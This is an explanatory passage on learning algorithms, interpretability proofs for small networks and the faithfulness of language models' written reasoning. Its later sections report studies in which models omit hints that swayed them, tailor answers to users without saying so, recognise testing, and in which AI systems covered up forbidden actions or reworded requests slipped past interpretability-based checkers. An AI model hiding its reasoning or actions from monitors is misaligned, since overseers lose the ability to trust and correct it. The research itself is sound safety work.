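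Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the idea with a related problem that has no discounting. You have an offer worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes. One contains 14 with probability 1/2 and the other contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. You can open both, but keep only one prize. If you could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected value of 11 against 10.6. The index *g* is the offer at which opening a box would just pay for itself:

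½ × (14 − g) = 1, so g = 12
⅕ × (18 − g) = 1, so g = 13

The second box has the higher index, and opening it first has a higher expected value (11.4) than opening the other box first (11.3). If the second box is empty, you can still open the other one.

### Settling on the worse option for good

An optimal learner can still end up choosing the worse option forever. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, proved this for a seller choosing among a finite set of prices. To see why it happens, suppose long experience has established that the robot's claw works 50 per cent of the time, while suction is new and all its possible success rates are equally plausible. The discount factor is 0.9.

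If suction fails on its first two attempts, its expected success rate is 1/4. Using it again would therefore cost 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 of a success on average. At best, one more attempt would reveal suction's true rate exactly. That knowledge would be worth, per later attempt,

∫ (x − 0.5) × 3(1 − x)² dx = 1/64, for x from 0.5 to 1

because it helps only if the rate is above 0.5. All later attempts together count as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 attempts, so the information is worth at most 9/64, or about 0.14. This is less than 0.25, and the optimal policy is to go back to the claw. Using the claw provides no information about suction, so the robot never tries suction again. Since suction actually works 60 per cent of the time, this happens in at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of runs.

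The robot's policy is rational, but the outcome is permanently wrong. An investigator who saw only years of claw use might suspect a fault. They would need to know the prior and the discount factor to judge the decision fairly.

The example also shows that two reasonable standards can conflict. The optimal robot isn't uniformly good, because its regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A uniformly good robot sometimes goes back to suction when the information is no longer worth the expected loss in reward, so it isn't optimal at this discount factor. Designers have to choose between the two standards based on how much they care about the distant future.

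More patience reduces the conflict. By the same calculation, a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up after four failures in a row, which happen in 2.6 per cent of runs, although it can also give up after longer, mixed sequences. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that as the discount factor approaches 1, an optimal learner's average loss per round approaches zero whatever the true success rates are. The proof requires a prior that is spread out smoothly enough, not just one that leaves every possibility open. They construct a prior that leaves every possibility open but puts extra weight on a single point. Under that prior, every optimal policy sticks with an inferior option forever at certain true rates, however patient the learner is.

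### Limits on computation

An exactly optimal policy can also take too long to calculate. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes the learner's situation with four numbers, the successes and failures of each option. Over 100 attempts, these numbers can take about 4.6 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can handle. Jacko found that exact solutions are feasible for much larger problems than researchers commonly believe. But 10,000 attempts allow about 417 trillion combinations. A robot processing a billion combinations per second would need almost five days before it could lift its first parcel. Thompson sampling needs only two random numbers per attempt.

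In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced bounded rationality, the idea that people and organisations choose with limited information, time and capacity to calculate. He argued that they often "satisfice", searching until they find an option that is good enough. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) applies this to learners with too little time to find the best option. A robot with 1,000 possible grips and 500 parcels couldn't try every grip even once, but on average it would need to examine only about ten to find one in the top tenth. Satisficing makes an acceptable result likely with much less searching, but it doesn't guarantee the best result, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable.

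Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a stricter standard, bounded optimality, in 1995. A program is bounded optimal if no other program running on the same machine has a higher expected payoff in a given class of environments. The standard counts the time a program spends computing, so a quick approximate rule can beat an exact method that delivers its answer too late. The guarantee holds only for that machine and those environments, and showing that no other program does better is usually very hard. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker version, in which the program only has to match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

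A robot that relies on approximations could at least report how good they are. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose five indicators of an autonomous system's competence at a task. One estimates the quality of the system's planning algorithm, and another compares its predicted outcomes with a standard set by the user. They have worked out methods for computing these two, but not yet for the other three.

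Bayesian learners face another problem with computation, because the theory assumes that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. A robot that has a program's full code would have to be certain at once whether the program's billionth output is even, although finding out might take years. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) sets a standard for reasoners that can't do this. Each day, a logical inductor gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which we can read as a probability. Imaginary traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if the statement is true. The prices meet the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is similar to the money-pump argument, but it counts only traders whose computing power is also limited.

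Suppose the program's outputs always turn out to be even. If the price of "the next output is even" kept falling below 0.9, a simple trader could buy each time and profit without limit, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes this argument for any pattern that a fast method can identify. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it combines more of the possible traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader has no incentive to trade. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't ensure that any particular price is good by a particular date. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, not which action to take.

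### What designers can deduce about a learner

Two robots with identical code can learn to make opposite choices if they get different results. The code fixes the learning rule, which turns data into choices, but the policy a robot follows a year later also depends on the data it has received. Before the robot is switched on, designers can usually deduce only a bound that holds for all the data their assumptions allow.

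The table gives such bounds for 10,000 parcels. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each grip's average and uses the grip with the highest total. The bonus is √(α ln t / 2s) after *t* attempts, *s* of them with that grip, so it is larger for grips the robot has rarely tried. The designer chooses α, which is 2.1 here.

| Rule | Assumption about results | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin each time | Fixed rates of 60% and 50% | Exactly 500 |
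| Try each once, then use the higher average | The same | At least 200 |
| UCB | The same | At most 408 |
| Thompson sampling | The same | About 45 from the leading term, plus a constant of unstated size |
| Exp3 | Any sequence fixed in advance | At most 167, compared with the better grip for that sequence |

The figure for UCB is the one guaranteed by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's formula, and UCB may typically perform much better. All these figures are averages over many runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that a single run of UCB can still have regret proportional to *n*, and that the probability of this falls fairly slowly as *n* grows.

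Exp3 doesn't assume that each grip has a fixed success rate, but it has to choose at random. If a learner is deterministic, an opponent with a copy of its code can work out which grip it will use next and make that grip fail and the other succeed. Over 10,000 attempts, the learner would fail every time, while one of the two grips would have failed at most 5,000 times. Exp3 avoids this by choosing randomly, with a higher probability for the grip with lower estimated losses. Because it sees only the result of the grip it chose, it divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that grip. The randomness makes each choice harder to predict, but Exp3 needs it to give a guarantee for every sequence of results.

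For short runs, designers can deduce much more. Thompson sampling depends only on the four counts, so software can go through all 4.6 million combinations for 100 attempts and calculate the exact probability of each choice. Jacko recommends such exact calculations over simulation. Some properties hold for any data and any number of attempts. For example, if both grips are safe for every parcel, the robot cannot learn to use an unsafe one, whatever results it gets.

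Bounds that assume fixed success rates can fail when learners change what they are learning about. Fudenberg and He describe commuters who choose between road B, which always has an expected delay of 1/2, and road A, whose expected delay equals the share of commuters using it. Newcomers start out expecting a delay of 3/4 on A. If they are very impatient, nobody ever tries A, even though it is empty. If they are very patient, half of them end up on A, raising its expected delay to 1/2. The average delay is 1/2 in both cases, so better individual learning does not reduce it. With a toll of 1/4 on road A, patient learners reduce the average delay to 7/16.

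### Replaying a learned decision

Kaufmann and colleagues define a policy as a method, possibly random, for choosing an action from the history of actions and results. To replay one of the robot's choices under Thompson sampling, an engineer therefore needs:

- the version of the software, including the part that generates random numbers;
- the prior and any other settings in force at the time;
- the successes and failures of each grip that the software had recorded by then;
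- the two random numbers, or the state of the random number generator just before it produced them.

The third item is easy to get wrong if results arrive late. A parcel that fell off a shelf an hour after the robot put it there may count as a failure in today's records, but the robot didn't have that information when it made its next choice. Jacko's full model therefore includes attempts whose results haven't arrived yet. It also has an "information state" for anything else that could affect a decision, such as outside evidence or the probability of errors in the records.

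Suppose the log shows one failure for suction, one success for the claw, and random numbers of 0.52 for suction and 0.48 for the claw. The replay shows that the robot used suction because 0.52 is higher, and that it had a 1 in 6 probability of doing so. This explanation is faithful but may not satisfy a customer whose parcel was dropped. If the customer asks whether one earlier result made the difference, the engineer also needs the complete history, in order, to change that result and rerun the learner with the same random numbers. As with the replay of the Tempe crash, once the new run makes a different choice, the log can't show what would have happened next.

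For a neural network, a saved copy of the learned numbers takes the place of the four counts. To trace how the network learned those numbers, engineers would also need the training data, the order in which the network received it, and the random choices made during training.

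## Small neural networks whose behaviour is proved from their weights

An engineer can replay a neural network's decisions from a saved copy, but the copy is a long list of learned numbers, called weights, that nobody chose individually. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's procedure from its weights. Researchers switch off or change parts of the network, observe the effect, and look for circuits, groups of connected parts that together do a recognisable job. If they understand the procedure well enough, they should be able to deduce what the network will do with untested inputs.

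### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 networks they trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks are transformers, the type used in today's language models, but each has only one layer and about 8,300 weights.

All 151 networks learned to do the task in roughly the same way:

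1. The network gives each of the four numbers a share of its "attention". The shares add up to 1, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.
2. It copies the four numbers into a set of scores for the 64 possible answers, in proportion to their shares.
3. It outputs the answer with the highest score.

If the input is 20, 7, 23, 22, then 23 gets about 76 per cent of the attention, 22 gets 22 per cent, 20 gets 2 per cent and 7 gets almost none, so 23 has the highest score. Even if the other three numbers are all 22, 23 still gets 53 per cent.

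This description is approximate. The order of the numbers has a slight effect, the last number also adds a little to the scores directly, and copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. Gross and colleagues had to account for these imperfections to prove how often a network is right.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, without using its mechanism. Each of the four positions can hold any of 64 numbers, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92 per cent, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network. But each extra position multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so a network that reads ten numbers would have about 10¹⁸ inputs to check.

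A shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages the contributions of the four numbers. Suppose the largest number is 23, the last is 22, and the others are 20 and 7. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on every simpler input made of 23, 22 and just one of the others, such as 20, 20, 23, 22 or 7, 7, 23, 22, then it is also right on the original input. They therefore only need to check combinations of the largest number, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 of these, with a few arrangements each. To avoid checking every arrangement, the proof assumes the least favourable order. If any of the simpler inputs might fail, it counts the original input as wrong, so the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

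The shortest proofs check only pairs of numbers. The network gives small numbers little attention, so these proofs treat them as a group and assume that the network copies whichever one would worsen its answer most.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
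| Check pairs, with the best handling of errors | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with simpler handling of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the pair-checking proof. Some of these guaranteed almost nothing. They also tested the approach on 604 other networks that took different quantities of numbers as input.

The difference between the last two rows comes from a trick that relies on knowing the mechanism. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, and both depend on a setting *y*. When *y* is 1, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. When *y* is 2, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. The sum is always at least 9, but a proof that uses the minimum of each part separately adds 0 and −1, so it guarantees only that the sum is at least −1. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly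 on *y* can move its average for each value of *y* into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the remainder is at least −1, so the same method guarantees a sum of at least 9.

### Why small errors accumulate

Gross and colleagues understood these networks about as well as anyone has understood a trained transformer, yet the accuracy their shortest proofs guaranteed was still 30 percentage points below the networks' actual accuracy. They attribute the gap to small parts of the weights that look like noise and fit no description. A proof has to assume that these parts combine in the worst possible way.

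Suppose a calculation adds up 100 leftover errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1 in size, but the worst case is 1, which is 10 times as large. If the next step adds up 100 such totals, the result is typically about 1, but the worst case is 100, which is 100 times as large. In the real networks, replacing each of the matrices that determine attention with a simplified version produced an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices avoids this but makes the proof longer.

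It can also be hard to tell which weights a model doesn't need. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traced how a model completes the word "acetylcholine", but they could not tell which weights improved its predictions and which were noise that did little or no harm.

The size of the guarantee can still help test the explanation. In some of the pair-checking proofs, networks whose attention more closely followed the simple rule in step 1 got tighter bounds for the same amount of work. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to competing explanations of networks that learn a problem from abstract algebra. The paper's own explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier ones. This is better evidence for an explanation than how convincing it sounds.

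### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case. In the leftovers example, this would mean assuming that the signs are unrelated unless there is evidence in the weights that they are related, and estimating the first total at about 0.1. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, is working on such estimates. It wants to calculate how a network behaves from its weights without running it on sample inputs.

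Sampling is usually easier, but it can miss rare failures, as the ACAS Xu collisions showed. AIcrowd, which worked with the center to organise a contest on estimating networks' behaviour from their weights, adds that a very capable system may recognise when it is being tested.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks released in 2026, shows how hard it is to prove even a tiny network's behaviour from its weights. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. One family takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. The smallest network the researchers describe in this family has two neurons and ten weights. It takes only two numbers, so it outputs the position of the smaller one.

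The researchers also constructed a version of this network by hand that is always right, and a few lines of algebra show why. After reading the first number, *x*, its two neurons contain

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)

so that a − b = x. After reading the second number, *y*, they contain

a′ = max(0, y − a + b) = max(0, y − x)
b′ = max(0, a − b − y) = max(0, x − y)

The score for the first position is a′ − b′ = y − x, and the score for the second is b′ − a′ = x − y. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher score. This proves, without running the network, that it is right for infinitely many inputs.

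The trained network uses nearly the same method, but two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes when *x* and *y* are very close together. The researchers used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

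| Weights | Numbers it reads | Accuracy | How well the researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

In the network with 432 weights, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others leave out a different position, which helps to locate the maximum. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, more than the trained one. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many connections, and nobody has matched them to neurons in the handmade network. Understanding a good way to do the task was not enough to predict how often the trained network fails. The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the network's accuracy from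 its weights as efficiently as sampling does.

The Alignment Research Center has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of networks with random weights. When the networks had many neurons in each layer, the estimates were more accurate than those from sampling. The center regards this as the first step of something like a proof by induction, in which the next step is to follow how training changes the network.

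These methods may never produce an explanation that people can read. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. The center wants an algorithm to predict networks that nobody can read, whereas Pérez-Acle's program that tests Goldbach's conjecture was easy to read but impossible to predict. An estimate is also weaker than a proof, because it can be wrong without any sign of error.

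### Reading a substitute for the network

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder, instead of trying to interpret the neurons directly. This second network rewrites the model's internal values as a combination of a few "features", and each feature gets a label based on the texts that activate it. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a substitute can produce the same results as the model by a different method, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list.

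Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* how this could mislead someone checking a model for safety. In their example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen concern the biological sense of "culture". After a slight rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and a checker who relied on them would let the request through.

They tested this on five families of models by replacing one word with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. The features were least stable in a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In its least stable layer, the overlap corresponds to about 8 of the 20 features staying the same, and only about 2 stayed the same when another model rephrased the whole sentence. A different kind of substitute for GPT-2, which imitates one part of the model's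 calculation, was the most stable. In its least stable layers, about 16 features stayed the same after the synonym replacement and about 11 after the rephrasing. The substitutes for newer models fell in between, and they also lost many features when the wording changed more.

Ladner and Althoff then used neural network verifiers to prove limits on how far a substitute's values can differ from the model's, for all inputs in a region around a sentence. The limits were fairly tight in GPT-2's early layers but much looser in later ones. Retraining one substitute for verification reduced the limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to survive a change of wording.

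GPT-2 may be part of the problem. It predicts a different next word after 21 per cent of the single-synonym substitutions, so a faithful account of it should sometimes change too. The verifiers also can't yet track a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to construct a separate region at each layer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a similar kind of agreement between a circuit and the complete network, but for image models.

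### Training networks that people can read

Researchers can avoid the substitute by training a network that is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero after each training step. In their sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains, so each neuron has only a few connections.

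The networks learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predict text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

One circuit decides whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has nine connections and works as follows:

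1. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention mechanism uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second.
3. If that value is positive, the network closes with a double mark. If it is negative, it uses a single one.

A second circuit led to a successful prediction about inputs outside the original task. The network has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 symbols give only 0.05, so the network should close a long nested list with only one bracket. When Gao and colleagues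 tested long lists, the complete network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability.

This is the kind of deduction an engineer would want before deploying a system. But interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues picked three that looked simple. The method also relies on deleting neurons by fixing them at their average values, which Gao and colleagues concede is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents four lines of evidence that the pruning method produces circuits that don't reflect how the network works.

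Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of such a network people can understand without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the passages where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered no more than 25 per cent. The rule also had to keep working on new text.

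| Network | Sampled non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network | 15% |
| A second sparse network, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| A dense network with the same design as the second | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the most readable network still have no reliable rule.

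Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of comparable ability. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still a challenge, and the researchers think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest building readable networks up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, in case large models use the same circuits. Another option is to train a sparse network to imitate a dense one only on an important subject, such as deception.

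Other designs make only the last step readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that replaces its internal state with a sum of three parts:

state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept has a label and its own list of numbers, which the model multiplies by the probability that the concept is active. Unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels. The model learns to predict text from the sum of all these multiplied lists, so a log can record how much each concept contributed. But the probabilities come from an ordinary transformer. An investigator could learn that the concept "legal language" influenced a word, but not why the transformer activated that concept.

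These designs increase model size much less than sparse weights do. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares small language models that use 623 concepts. The ordinary version has 4.21 million parameters, while four concept-based versions have between 4.92 and 9.78 million, which is 17 to 132 per cent more.

### How much understanding is enough?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models after the fact. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its users won't know where. Rudin also rejected the common view that interpretable models must be less accurate. In one of her examples, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether someone would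 be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts used.

Ladner and Althoff's results support Rudin's warning about separate explanations. Her claim about accuracy is convincing for tables of meaningful facts such as age and previous offences, but much harder to defend for language. Nobody has a short list of rules that can write code, and the readable networks that come closest need at least 100 times the computation.

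In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata doubts that networks are as tangled as most researchers believe. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known image network were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis and thinks that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If that is right, designers may not need to build networks specially to be readable. But labelling neurons is only the first step towards a proof. Gross and colleagues knew what the main parts of their tiny transformers did, yet their shortest proofs guaranteed only 70 per cent accuracy.

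Many researchers have decided that partial understanding is worth pursuing for its own sake. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. These methods don't require knowing what the rest of the network does, so they can improve the chances of catching a problem but can't rule one out.

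Anthropic has made a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into readable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve, and Lindsey gives several reasons for the new urgency:

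- Developers need to understand misbehaviour in current models, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will affect later ones.
- Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as a way of monitoring it. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

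One of the more promising tools translates a model's internal values into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a language model together, one to describe a list of internal values and the other to reconstruct the values from that description alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the tool to find cases where the model's internal values indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

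Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but doesn't explicitly reward faithful ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

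## Language-model agents, their written reasoning and repeatable runs

Tools that read a network's internals are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence, so people who oversee language models depend heavily on the text the models write. An agent built on a language model leaves a lot of it. The software around the model runs a loop:

1. It puts together a prompt containing the designer's instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and everything that has happened so far.
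2. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this step.
3. If the text contains a tool call, a command in a fixed format such as "search flights", the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the software reaches its limit on steps.

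Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they call a tool or answer. If a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Oslo that arrives before noon, the log might contain the request, the search results, a paragraph comparing three flights, the booking command and the airline's confirmation. Unlike Uber's log, this one seems to include an explanation of why the machine did what it did.

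A language model's written reasoning is just more text from the same model, unlike the beliefs in a BDI agent's log, and nothing in the loop checks that it matches the real causes of the booking. If the model picked a flight because it was at the top of the list, the reasoning might still include only the flight's price and arrival time.

### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

The reasoning can affect the answer, since the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. Researchers measure this effect by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises mixed results. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which uses inserted mistakes,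 likewise links the reasoning's effect on the answer to the difficulty of the task.

A different test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Researchers at Anthropic used this test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) describes their experiment in *Lie to Me* and runs a similar one on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then gets the same question with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges this.

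The score counts only cases where the hint changed the answer. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those, the score is 25 per cent. In the Anthropic experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so detail wasn't a sign of faithfulness. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the scores modestly before they levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

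The models Young tested did better, scoring from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its score. But the result depended heavily on the judging method. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

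| Hint towards a wrong answer | Times it worked | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden-looking data in the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
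| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods can diverge widely on the professor hint, probably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion had decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with Claude as judge, almost twice its score in the Anthropic experiments. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge's definition was broader and the model may have changed. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the exact hint and the judge's instructions.

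A model can also fail the test unfairly. It may switch to the hinted answer for a reason unrelated to the hint, in which case there was no influence for its reasoning to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended, so that a random guess is unlikely to match the hint.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all a user sees. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time and the answer about 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning mentioned it 93 per cent of the time and the answer never did. Young infers that models systematically suppress mention of the hint in their answers. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, but an investigator who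 has only the answers would still miss most of the hints.

### When the influence arrives through a tool

Exam questions represent an agent's work poorly, because an agent gets much of its information from emails, files and web pages, and any of these can sway it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the model might tailor its answer to the user. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Extra text shows which way the user leans, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails and browsing history. The researchers put the same text in either the user's message or the result of a tool call.

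They then took the answers that followed the user's preference and measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor them. This is a stricter test than whether the reasoning mentions the preference at all. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often with raw material than with a summary.

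For someone supervising an agent, the more useful figure is the share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference without a recorded decision:

unrecorded cases = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning omits the decision in 40 per cent of those, the figure is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the two sources. Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and look for tailored answers. Access to the reasoning detectably helped it only when the preference was in the user's message.

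Some answers would probably have matched the user's preference anyway. The researchers excluded cases where the model took a firm position without the extra text, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The models also continued from a tool call that the researchers had written, so the experiment doesn't cover how an agent decides what to look up.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for overseeing advanced models. Reasoning can still help catch problems, and other researchers, whom Young cites, argue that it can be highly informative for a monitor even when it isn't a complete account of the model's calculation. A supervisor has good grounds to step in if an agent writes that it will hide an error from the user, but learns much less from the absence of such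 a statement.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

If the stated reasons are uncertain, an investigator might at least want to run the decision again. The obvious obstacle is the random choice of tokens. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random it is. The model gives each token *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and its probability is

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

If two possible tokens score 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73 per cent of the time at a temperature *T* of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. At 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token. This should make the output the same every time, but commercial services still give varying answers at that setting.

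The variation comes from rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, as it does in the ACAS Xu networks. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changing order to the way servers batch requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The paper rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor's many parallel cores add up their results in whatever order they finish, because the operations that a language model normally uses to produce text always give the same result for the same batch.

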